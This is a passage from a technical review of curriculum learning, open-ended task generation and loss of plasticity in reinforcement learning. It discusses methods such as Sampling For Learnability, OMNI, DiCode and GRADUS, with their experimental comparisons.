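Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, questioned whether the estimates of regret were finding useful levels at all. They compared them with a simpler measure for tasks that an agent either passes or fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the task's learnability is

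$$p\,(1-p)$$

Learnability can be read as the chance of success, p, times the room for improvement, 1 − p. It is also the variance of the result, so it is highest when the agent's performance is least consistent. A task that the agent solves half the time has a learnability of 0.25. This falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 0.9 and to 0.0475 at a success rate of 0.05.

True regret ranks levels differently. If every level is solvable and success scores 1, regret is 1 − p, where p is the success rate, so a level with a success rate of 0.05 has a regret of 0.95 and ranks far above a level with a success rate of 0.5. Regret is therefore highest on the levels where the agent has the most left to learn, which may not be where it can learn fastest.

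A similar calculation applies to language models. Some methods of reinforcement learning have a model answer the same question several times and compare the answers. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the question. With n attempts, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is

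$$1-p^{n}-(1-p)^{n}$$

With two attempts, this is exactly twice the learnability. The table shows the chance with eight.

| Success rate | Learnability | Chance that eight answers include both right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A developer could save computation by choosing questions that the model gets right about half the time, and replacing them as it improves. But the developer could also keep harder questions and let the model make more attempts at each. With 64 attempts at a question, a model with a success rate of 0.05 would produce both right and wrong answers 96 per cent of the time. In this case, the curriculum saves computation but isn't necessary. If the success rate is zero, no number of attempts will help, and the model has to learn something else first.

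### The test of regret-based curricula

Rutherford and colleagues examined 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task. The maximum Monte Carlo score did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. The positive value loss score correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it was also high for levels the robot had already mastered. The researchers suspect that a robot that sees only part of its surroundings predicts its own performance poorly, which makes any estimate based on those predictions unreliable.

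The levels each method kept for training make the problem clearer. The table gives averages over all of training for three runs. It includes the researchers' own method, Sampling For Learnability.

| Method | Average success rate on its chosen levels | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Prioritised replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.84 | 0.02 |
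| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Sampling For Learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The regret-based methods had filled their collections with levels the agent could already solve. The average learnability of the levels in these collections was about the same as that of random levels.

Sampling For Learnability measures success directly. At regular intervals, it generates several thousand random levels, has the agent attempt each one, and keeps those with the highest learnability. The agent then trains on a mixture of these levels and new random ones, or in some experiments only on the chosen levels. Like XLand's filter, this requires many attempts that don't train the agent.

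Rutherford and colleagues compared the methods in four settings. In one, a robot used laser distance readings to drive to a goal without hitting anything. In another, four robots had to do this at once. The other two were Minigrid, a set of simple mazes, and XLand-Minigrid, a flat grid version of XLand with three million combinations of rules and goals. They ran each method ten times with one robot and in Minigrid, and five times with four robots and in XLand-Minigrid.

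The researchers chose the main learning settings to suit domain randomisation and then used them for every method, which made it a demanding baseline. With four robots, neither prioritised replay nor ACCEL beat domain randomisation. In Minigrid, most methods, including domain randomisation, did about equally well on human-designed mazes. These results suggest that much of the apparent advantage of earlier curricula came from particular test conditions.

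Sampling For Learnability did better than domain randomisation in all four settings. With one robot, however, every method had a similar average success rate over 10,000 random solvable levels. When the researchers retested each agent on the levels where it had done worst, those trained with Sampling For Learnability failed less often. The curriculum therefore produced a more general agent if generality means adequate performance on nearly every task, but random sampling was already about as good if it means a high average.

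In the four-robot setting, each method received the same number of learning updates, but Sampling For Learnability was slower because of its extra trial attempts. A run took about 25 hours on one machine, compared with 18 for ACCEL. With one robot and in XLand-Minigrid, Sampling For Learnability had about the same computing time as a leading rival and still did best.

A cruder rule gave equal priority to every level that the agent solved sometimes but not always. It did worse than ranking levels by learnability, but still beat all the earlier methods in the single-robot setting and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out levels that are impossible or already mastered. The set of mastered levels grows during training, so even this crude rule changes the task distribution.

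Regret itself also worked well when the researchers could calculate it. With one robot, choosing the levels with the lowest success rates matched Sampling For Learnability when the method was limited to levels known to be solvable. Without that limit, it did poorly because it kept choosing impossible levels.

### Kinetix

Mazes differ mainly in layout. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the same curriculum on more varied tasks, set in a simulated two-dimensional world of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The agent must always make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. Depending on the parts, this may require walking on two legs, landing a spacecraft, playing pinball or throwing something with a catapult. The physics never changes, but the solutions have very different structures.

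Matthews and colleagues generated tens of millions of random levels in three sizes and tested the agents on 74 hand-designed ones. Each method trained agents for five billion steps. Sampling For Learnability beat domain randomisation at every size. The resulting agent solved most of the small test levels and some of the medium ones without practising on them. On the large levels, its progress was slow and uneven.

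Random sampling did especially badly on the large levels, where the trained agent performed worse than one that acted at random. Larger random levels are more often impossible, so the agent had fewer chances to learn. Prioritised replay and ACCEL were not significantly better than random sampling on either medium or large levels. This agrees with Rutherford and colleagues' results and suggests that changing the mix of tasks is not enough if the rule for changing it picks the wrong ones.

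In the Kinetix level Car-Ramp, a car has to jump a gap, but it must first drive away from the goal to build up speed. An agent that practised only this level for a billion steps never reached the goal. An agent trained on random large levels succeeded about 5 per cent of the time in its first encounters with Car-Ramp, and succeeded reliably after a little practice. Its general training had raised the task's learnability from zero to about 0.0475, which was enough for the agent to learn the level.

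Matthews and colleagues saw this on only 2 of the 74 levels, although general training made learning faster on most of the large ones. The result supports the variety claim for these two levels and this learning algorithm. Like POET's comparison with direct training, it provides little evidence about shift, because the baseline agent trained on a single level.

Changing the mix can also make an agent worse at tasks it no longer trains on. In a single run, Matthews and colleagues trained an agent on small levels, then medium ones, then small ones again. Its performance on medium levels rose during the middle stage and fell when training returned to small ones.

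### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Monette and colleagues tried to give curricula a stronger mathematical basis. Their method assigns a probability to each level in a collection and gradually raises the probability of levels with high scores, with a penalty for concentrating probability on too few levels. They prove that a simplified version reaches an approximate equilibrium when the score is regret. The proof doesn't cover learnability as the score, or the version they used in practice.

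Over ten runs, their method beat earlier ones in two of three environments. The largest gain was in XLand-Minigrid, but it appeared only when they used learnability as the score. In Minigrid, where they could calculate regret exactly, using true regret as the score produced the agents that did best on their worst levels. This further suggests that the weakness of earlier methods was in how they estimated regret.

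They also extended learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes. The extended score is high when an agent's results on a level vary a lot and its average result there is close to its average across all levels. In Craftax, a complex survival game, their method beat prioritised replay. It did better with a fixed collection of levels than with one that kept replacing old levels with new ones. They suggest that replacement may be unnecessary when most random levels are already useful. The agent did not need a stream of new tasks, although the probability of sampling each level still changed during training.

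*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) presented PATH, a method that makes the order of levels explicit. Each level leads to slightly harder ones, for example with an added obstacle. The agent follows many random paths and moves to the next level on a path only after reaching a set score. Later, PATH trains the agent more on parts of the network of paths where estimated regret is high. It also returns to the easy starting levels, partly so that the agent can relearn anything it has forgotten.

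Liu and Chen report that agents trained with PATH generalise substantially better in mazes and on obstacle courses than agents trained with domain randomisation, prioritised replay or ACCEL. They did not compare PATH with Sampling For Learnability, so the result doesn't establish that PATH is the best available curriculum. Their theory assumes that once an agent has mastered one level on a path, it can learn the next within a limited amount of practice. This is reasonable when each level adds one wall to a maze, but for most sets of real tasks nobody knows an order that meets this assumption.

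### An older dispute about order

Researchers argued about training order long before these methods existed. In *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993), Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. The network failed when it received simple and complex sentences together from the start, but succeeded when it began with simple sentences and gradually received more complex ones. It also succeeded on the full mixture if its memory was short at first and grew during training, so the mix of sentences did not have to change during training.

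Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found the opposite in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence* (1999). Similar networks learned well from the full mixture and tended to do worse when they started with simple sentences. The disadvantage grew when the artificial language was made more natural by restricting which nouns and verbs could go together. Elman had shown that one network failed with one training procedure, and a different set-up removed the failure.

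*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2021) compared easy-first, hard-first and random orders for image classification. With ordinary training times, the order made little difference. Starting with easy images helped when training time was short or when many labels were wrong.

Training order may matter more in reinforcement learning because an agent that never reaches the goal of a maze may get no information about how to reach it. An image classifier is given the right answer even when it gets a difficult image wrong, so it can still learn from the mistake. This would explain why a random order is usually adequate for classifying images but can fail badly on Kinetix's large levels.

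### Necessity or a saving in computation

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) argues that random sampling is insufficient for open-ended learning. As the space of tasks grows, the chance of drawing a useful one can shrink exponentially. If a useful task needs 20 features to be right, and each independently has an even chance, about one random task in a million will be useful. With 40 features, the chance falls to about one in a trillion, and no realistic amount of computing would make up for that.

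The differences in the experiments are much smaller. In Rutherford and colleagues' data, the levels chosen by Sampling For Learnability had an average learnability of 0.22, compared with about 0.01 for random levels. If learning depended only on total learnability, an agent would need roughly 20 random levels to learn as much as from one chosen level. That is a large saving, before subtracting the computation used to find the chosen levels, but random sampling would still be possible.

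Like the XLand ablations, these comparisons omit the fairest baseline, a fixed mix of solvable levels with many at every difficulty. On Kinetix's large levels, training on one unselected mix did not succeed within five billion steps, but a better mix or a longer run might have.

The evidence therefore supports changing the tasks mainly to save computation and to improve an agent's performance on its worst tasks. It doesn't show that a general agent needs a shifting distribution of tasks. The difference between helpful and necessary may not matter much to a developer with a limited budget, who in practice can't use a method that takes a thousand times as long.

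Curricula that select from random levels also face Jiang's problem. If only one level in a trillion is useful, 5,000 candidates will almost certainly include none, and the agent will have nothing to learn from, however well the system ranks them. Avoiding this requires a better way of producing tasks.

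## Generating new and meaningful tasks without end

A curriculum over a fixed set of tasks stops helping once the agent has learned what it can from them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that AdA came close to this point. New abilities became rarer after about a month of training, even though AdA had a pool of 25 billion tasks. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on the richness of the tasks and the size of the network. They expect POET to stall in the same way once its agents can cross every terrain its settings allow.

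A program that freely combines objects and goals can generate tasks without limit, but most of them are useless. Many are impossible, and most of those an agent can learn are trivial variants of tasks it already knows. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that gets stuck rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Learnability scores don't prevent this, because an arrangement that the agent gets right half the time scores highest even if it barely differs from earlier ones.

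### Two definitions of open-endedness

A process is open-ended, roughly, if it never runs out of new things worth learning from. Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, make this precise by imagining an observer who watches a series of products, such as tasks or trained agents, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t. The series is novel if

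$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means that an observer who stops learning at any point will keep meeting products that are harder to predict. The series is learnable if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]\quad\text{whenever } t<t'<T$$

so that seeing more of the series always improves the prediction. An open-ended system must be both novel and learnable.

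A television showing random noise fails the novelty test because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and has nothing more to discover. If someone keeps switching to channels with unrelated kinds of noise, the television stays surprising but fails the learnability test, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones. The result also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended to an engineering student but incomprehensible to a mouse. The observer's measure of error determines which differences count, so the definition doesn't specify which tasks are meaningful.

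Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. By definition, it would do a wide range of tasks better than any person, so it would have to keep making discoveries that are new to people. A model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be endlessly novel to an observer who can learn everything in it. They accept that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, since any superhuman system will have trained on finite data, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance, because people seldom record in full how ideas and inventions develop.

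This last step is about efficiency, so it does not show that open-endedness is essential. The argument also concerns superhuman intelligence, a much higher standard than general ability. In Hughes and colleagues' own examples, open-endedness and generality occur separately. They count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended but narrow, and language models as general but not open-ended. They also note that a language model might become open-ended by recombining ideas in its input and checking them against some external test, which would not require changing its weights.

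Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can produce novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. They instead measure how much an agent must know to earn a given reward ρ:

$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ \ge\ \rho}\ \mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$$

Here θ is the unknown facts about the environment, A is the agent's action, and r̄ is the average reward for that action. 𝕀(θ; A) is how much information about θ the choice of action reflects. B, the bit-equivalent, is therefore the least information an agent needs to earn an average reward of ρ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that its average bit-equivalent over T steps grows at least in proportion to T.

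Most familiar bandits fail this test. Identifying the best of eight arms takes at most three bits, however long the agent plays. Infinitely many arms don't help if their payouts are unrelated, because the average bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of T.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that passes. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a fixed hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives their total value, plus some noise. Turning on an unfamiliar switch lowers the total by 1 on average, but about 16 per cent of switches have positive values. An agent that knows a switch's value and turns it on only if that value is positive gains about 0.083 per switch on average. Knowing the values of 1,200 switches therefore adds about 100 to the expected total, and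 learning another 1,200 adds about 100 more.

Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can sustain open-ended learning by gradually considering more switches. An agent that considers only a fixed number eventually stops improving, while a standard algorithm that considers every switch at once turns on so many bad ones that its expected reward falls without limit.

In this example, an agent benefits from learning forever even though its task and environment never change. The agent widens what it tries to learn, much as a curriculum would. Zhu and Van Roy also show that a version in which every reward is 0 or 1 is open-ended. In that version, an agent could reach an expected success rate of 99 per cent after learning about a finite number of switches, and everything it learned later would add less than one percentage point. An agent that only has to be good enough can therefore stop learning at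 some point, even in an open-ended environment. The definition of open-endedness so far covers only bandits, where actions don't affect future situations.

### Filtering out boring tasks

OMNI uses a language model to judge which learnable tasks are interesting. People have written a great deal about what they find interesting, and Zhang, Lehman and colleagues expect a model trained on that text to reproduce human judgements better than any formula.

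OMNI first finds tasks on which the agent's performance is changing. It keeps a fast and a slow running average of the success rate on each task, and favours tasks with a large gap between the two. If the fast average is 0.3 and the slow one is 0.1, the agent is improving. If success depends on a coin toss, both averages settle at 0.5 and the task gets little practice, even though a success rate of 0.5 gives the highest possible learnability. OMNI then gives the language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to pick out which others are interesting. OMNI cuts the sampling weight of each task labelled boring to a thousandth of its value.

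The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They used 15 distinct tasks, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 repeats, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The table gives the median of ten runs, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time.

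| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Average success on distinct tasks | Distinct tasks learned, out of 15 | Distinct and repeated tasks learned, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 52% | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and interest | 78% | 14 | 82 |

With random choice, the agent spent about 91 per cent of its practice on impossible tasks, so learning progress alone is the fairer baseline. The language model's filter worked almost as well as an idealised filter that the researchers built for comparison. None of the three methods gave the agent a fixed random mix of the 15 distinct tasks, a comparison that would have tested whether the mix also needed to change.

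In a second experiment, GPT-4 invented tasks for a simulated kitchen and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. When the agent could find a potato and a knife but couldn't pick up an apple, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. Agents trained this way learned 13 tasks, while agents trained on randomly generated tasks learned 2 with a learning-progress curriculum and none without it.

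This gap is better evidence about the tasks than about the agents. The researchers tested agents only on tasks that had come up in training, and a random task could require up to ten successive changes to the kitchen. GPT-4 clearly proposed more learnable tasks, but the researchers did not give the agents a common test that could show which was more general.

### Writing the task as a program

The kitchen limited GPT-4 to goals involving the objects already in it. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also let the language model write the environment and the reward. In principle, this allows any task that a computer can simulate, although its experiments used only one physics simulator and a small wheeled robot.

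The system keeps an archive of tasks that the robot has learned or failed to learn. It picks one at random, retrieves similar ones, and prompts the language model to describe a new task that is interesting and learnable. The model then writes a program that sets up the scene, moves its parts, calculates the reward and decides when an attempt ends. If the program doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix the code. The system also prompts the model to compare the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and discards the task if it adds nothing interesting.

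The robot then trains on the task, starting from the policy it learned for the most similar task it has solved. After the robot learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. After the robot failed an obstacle course, the system proposed one with fewer obstacles. In one of five short runs, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6.

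Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version that had no archive and another that ignored whether tasks were interesting. The full system produced significantly more varied tasks, and more tasks that were new, suitably difficult and eventually solved. However, for the second comparison, a language model decided which tasks counted as interestingly new, which favours a system that already filters tasks this way.

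The system must also detect whether the robot has succeeded. Faldor and colleagues found that models that interpret images were not accurate enough at this, so the language model writes a separate checking function for each task. In a study with 50 participants, people's judgements matched the functions' results only 72.7 per cent of the time. A wrong result can also affect later tasks, because the system builds on tasks it has recorded as solved.

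Faldor and colleagues trained a specialist policy for each task and did not test whether any policy worked on other tasks. OMNI-EPIC therefore shows that a language model can keep producing varied and learnable tasks, at least over short runs, but provides no evidence that training on them produces a general agent.

### Generating steps towards a difficult game

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) trained a single agent and tested it on worlds it had not seen. Their system, DiCode, generates practice levels for Craftax, the survival game that Monette and colleagues also used to test curricula. To get far in Craftax, a player must gather materials, make tools and armour, and then fight down through a series of floors.

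To create a new level, DiCode starts from an earlier one that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing variants, if any, the agent mostly fails. A language model receives a description of this level and the agent's success rates, then describes a new level and writes its code. The code can change the starting equipment, the surroundings, the goal and some of the rules, such as how much damage an enemy does. DiCode runs each program briefly and discards those that crash. For example, one early level provided workstations and materials for making iron armour, and a later variant removed them.

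The agent spends a fifth of its practice on the ordinary game. When it reaches the goal in a generated level, it earns a bonus of at least twice its recent average score in the ordinary game. Without this bonus, the agent would collect easy rewards and ignore the goal, and the level would look harder than it was.

Mitsides and colleagues trained agents with each method for two billion steps and tested them on 1,024 new Craftax worlds. They ran the main methods eight times and the altered versions of DiCode five times.

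| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| DiCode | 48.6 |
| Starting from random earlier levels | 46.4 |
| Using a smaller language model (30 billion parameters instead of 235 billion) | 44.4 |
| Changing only the goal | 42.8 |
| Ordinary random worlds, with no generated levels | 41.6 |
| Generating levels without information about the agent or earlier levels | 41.1 |

DiCode's agents defeated a gnome warrior in 15 per cent of games and a gnome archer in 11 per cent, while the baseline agents never defeated either. DiCode's agents also made iron armour in 47 per cent of games, compared with 15 per cent for the best baseline. However, the step count doesn't include the computation used to run DiCode's language model.

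In Craftax, the strongest baseline was generating a fresh random world for every game. Prioritised replay and Sampling For Learnability, which could choose only among terrain layouts, did no better. A curriculum helped only when it could create situations that rarely occur in the ordinary game.

In the bottom row of the table, which bears directly on the shift claim, the same language model wrote levels without information about the agent. Those levels did not help at all, so the content of useful levels had to suit what the agent could already do. It is less clear that the levels had to come in a particular order, because no variant trained a new agent on DiCode's successful levels in shuffled order. XLand lacked this test too. The agents also played only one game, so the experiment shows that generated tasks can build difficult skills but provides little evidence about breadth.

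### Tasks for language-model agents

Developers also generate tasks for language models that act through software tools, such as functions that search a shop or change a flight booking. Many plausible requests are impossible to fulfil with these tools. *CuES* (Mai, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having an agent explore the software before writing tasks. The agent favours actions it has not yet tried in its current situation. A language model then turns sequences of successful actions into goals, an agent attempts each goal, and a judging model rejects those the agent did not achieve. Finally, the system adds hints to the surviving tasks to create easier versions.

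Mai and colleagues used these tasks to train a 14-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, then tested it on the benchmarks' own tasks. Its success rate rose from 14 to 45 per cent on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and from 24 to 64 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. It rose from 32 to 44 per cent on a test of using tools over several turns of conversation. These gains are relative to the model before this training, so they don't show how the generated tasks compare with tasks written by people.

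Even with exploration, many candidates failed the check. With the standard settings, about 62 per cent passed in AppWorld and 17 per cent in WebShop. Adding a list of important concepts to guide exploration raised WebShop's pass rate to 21 per cent and made its tasks less repetitive, but also less similar to the tasks in the benchmark.

Keeping only tasks solved at the first attempt also gradually fills the collection with easy ones. If a language model has a 10 per cent chance of mishandling each rule in a task, the system will keep 90 per cent of tasks with one rule but only 53 per cent of tasks with six.

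Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed GRADUS to repair difficult tasks instead of discarding them. A language model first lists what each action does under each condition. For example, cancelling a flight may lead to a refund or a refusal, depending on the ticket. The system combines these outcomes into longer tasks and records those it has covered so it can focus on the rest. It writes a reference solution for each task and has an agent attempt the task without seeing it. If the agent's result differs from the reference solution's, a language model judges whether the task or the attempt is at fault, and the system revises the faulty one.

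Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41 per cent of the tasks that passed in the first round, but 75 per cent of those rescued in the second round and 83 per cent of those rescued in the third. This suggests that simple filtering would have removed many of the most demanding tasks.

Ping and colleagues compared GRADUS with three other ways of generating tasks, using the same language model to write the tasks, eight-billion-parameter student and amount of data for each. On six sets of benchmark tasks kept out of training, the student averaged 39 per cent before training, between 45 and 59 per cent after training on the other methods' tasks, and 76 per cent after training on those from GRADUS. The other methods' later examples mostly repeated familiar combinations of rules and outcomes.

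In a related experiment, GRADUS generated especially hard test tasks. Two people checked them and judged all the retail tasks correct, but only 87.5 per cent of the airline tasks and 90.5 per cent of the in-car assistant tasks. Comparing the results of running two solutions, as the system does, therefore does not always catch faulty tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which had written the tasks, solved those that both people accepted 43 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 85 to 89 per cent on the original benchmarks. A model can thus generate valid tasks that it cannot yet solve reliably.

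GRADUS did not adapt its tasks to the student. Ping and colleagues reused the same collection for a larger model of a different design, which did about as well or better on five of the six sets. This seems to conflict with DiCode, where levels made without regard to the agent's ability were useless. A likely explanation is that GRADUS's students first learned by imitating worked solutions, so they could learn from tasks they would have failed, while DiCode's agent had to learn from rewards it earned through its own attempts. Matching tasks to an agent's current ability matters less when the agent has solutions to imitate.

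Training on generated tasks may not help much beyond the software they were generated for. Ping and colleagues also tested four other models with eight billion parameters, which their developers had trained on broad collections of synthetic tasks. These models averaged 40 to 49 per cent on the same six sets, not much above the 39 per cent that GRADUS's student scored before training. The collections were not designed for these benchmarks, but the result shows that training on many generated tasks does not automatically prepare a model for unfamiliar rules.

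### Whether kind matters beyond number

Practising meaningfully different tasks seems to help more than the same amount of practice on superficial variants. The clearest evidence is OMNI's Crafter experiment, in which every agent had 100 million steps. Agents that spent less practice on repeats that changed only a number learned more of the distinct tasks, and more tasks overall, including the repeats. OMNI also did better when the boring tasks were synonyms, such as "collect wood" and "gather wood", which increased the number of tasks without adding anything new to learn.

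However, OMNI changed the difficulty of the tasks as well as their kind. The distinct tasks included advanced steps such as making better tools, while the repeats often required more of something the agent could already collect. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the agent spending more time on the next difficult step.

Rich surroundings may matter even when the instructions are simple. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) describes experiments designed to isolate how features of the environment affect generalisation. An agent with a standard neural network learned to follow instructions it had not seen in training, though not entirely consistently. The paper suggests that agents may generalise well when they learn in a rich environment rather than a simple, abstract one. This agrees with AdA's result that varied landscapes were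 more useful than an empty room with the same number of tasks. Both comparisons vary the setting more than the goals or rules, so they support only part of the claim about variety.

In DiCode, varying only the goal raised the average score by about 1 point over ordinary random worlds, and varying the starting conditions and rules as well raised it by 7. This fits Zhang, Kong and colleagues' argument that new rules matter more than new goals. But many of DiCode's changes made the game easier, for example by giving the agent better equipment, so they may have helped by making difficult skills reachable rather than by adding variety.

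GRADUS and its rivals provided the same amount of data but covered different ranges of behaviour, so comparing them helps show the effect of variety when quantity is fixed. But GRADUS also corrected its tasks more thoroughly, so variety can't account for the whole difference. When Ping and colleagues removed the record of covered outcomes, a larger student model's score on ambiguous requests to an in-car assistant fell from 60 to 52 per cent. Removing variation in how users worded their requests lowered it further, to 46 per cent, although this variation didn't change the required actions. A change in wording can make tasks meaningfully different for an agent that must work out what a person wants.

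Having many training tasks can also be enough if the test tasks have the same form. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers that learned to solve new problems differing from the training problems only in their numerical values. Whether an agent needs semantically rich tasks therefore depends on the range of tasks used to judge its generality.

A cleaner test would train some agents on many kinds of task and others on few, with the two sets matched for size, difficulty and the share of tasks an agent can solve. It would then test every agent on kinds of task in neither set. The main comparisons for OMNI, OMNI-EPIC, DiCode, CuES and GRADUS lack this control. Banyan makes part of it possible, because researchers can change its floor plans, objects and recipe structures separately.

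## What repeated changes of task do to a network's ability to learn

A curriculum or task generator gives an agent a changing stream of tasks. A network trained on such a stream may lose old skills, and after enough changes it may also become worse at learning new ones. Both effects matter for the shift claim, because a changing mix of tasks has to help the agent more than it harms it. They also matter for the never-stop claim, because an agent can't benefit from endless learning if it gradually loses the ability to learn.

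### How a network forgets

Forgetting happens because different tasks use the same weights. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 2. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 0. Training on A raises both weights equally until each is 1. Training on B then lowers w₁ to 0 but leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ is multiplied by 0 in task B. The network now outputs 1 on task A instead of 2.

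The network could perform both tasks, since weights of 0 and 2 solve A and B exactly. Training on the two tasks together finds these weights. Alternating between them also works, because each further round of A and then B halves the remaining error on A. The network forgot A only because it trained on B for a long time without any more training on A.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) review the remedies in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. Some methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, rehearsal methods mix old experience into the new training, and others give each task its own part of the network. But protected weights are hard to revise if the old knowledge turns out to be wrong, rehearsal takes storage or extra computation, and separate parts eventually fill the network or make it grow.

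An agent trained with CLEAR, a rehearsal method, kept its earlier skills while cycling through several tasks, and it learned a new task about as quickly late in training as early on. Meinert and colleagues call this unusually direct evidence that an agent can both remember and keep learning, although it covers only a small family of tasks.

They also point out that a drop in performance on an old task does not always mean the network has forgotten it. A robot may still know how to clear and lay a table but be unable to tell which the family wants. Performance can also fall sharply just after a change of task and then recover, so researchers who test only at the end of each task will miss the dip.

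### How a network stops learning

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things, whether or not it remembers old ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) demonstrated it with a long series of equally difficult tasks. In each task, a network learned to distinguish a different pair of object types, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 photographs. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear classifier, or worse.

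The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, did well until the friction first changed and then got worse and worse. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported that agents cycling through a series of Atari games also lost the ability to learn good policies.

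A network begins training with small, random weights, so its units (the simple elements that make up each layer) respond to different things. Dohare and colleagues found that three things tended to change as plasticity declined:

- Some units stopped responding to any input. The training signal cannot pass through such a unit, so the weights leading into it stop changing. In one experiment with 800 tasks, up to a quarter of the units died.
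- The weights grew, which can slow learning.
- The units became more alike, which left the network with fewer distinct signals to build on.

These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the loss worse without worsening these three measures. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, write that the causes are still not clearly identified. They found that in PPO, how random the agent's actions are significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

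### Replacing unused units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units with new random ones as training proceeds. It keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here hᵢ is the output of unit i, the w's are the weights on its outgoing connections, and η is 0.99. A unit scores low if its output is usually close to zero or if later units give that output little weight. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't immediately change what the network does. It doesn't replace new units for a set number of updates. In a typical setting, it replaces about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

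This kept networks able to learn throughout the series of image tasks. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it also largely kept them able to learn in the walking-robot experiments. In the image tasks, the penalty alone kept a network improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Loss of plasticity can therefore be avoided when tasks change, at least in these settings.

Continual backpropagation helps less with forgetting. Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, thinks the ideas behind the algorithm can cure forgetting, but Meinert and colleagues note that it has no explicit means of keeping skills that current experience doesn't use. A unit needed only for an earlier task may appear useless during the current one.

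### Size, speed of change and long training

Larger networks keep their plasticity for longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in turn, using five billion tokens (pieces of text) for each language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. The models had from 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding those that represent individual tokens.

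The smallest models became slower to learn Vietnamese after just one cycle. A model with 83 million parameters began to get worse only after the seventh. The largest model at first got slightly better at learning Vietnamese as the cycles went on, but later got worse. Doubling a model's size less than doubled the training it could take before losing plasticity. These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment doesn't show how soon a frontier model would be affected.

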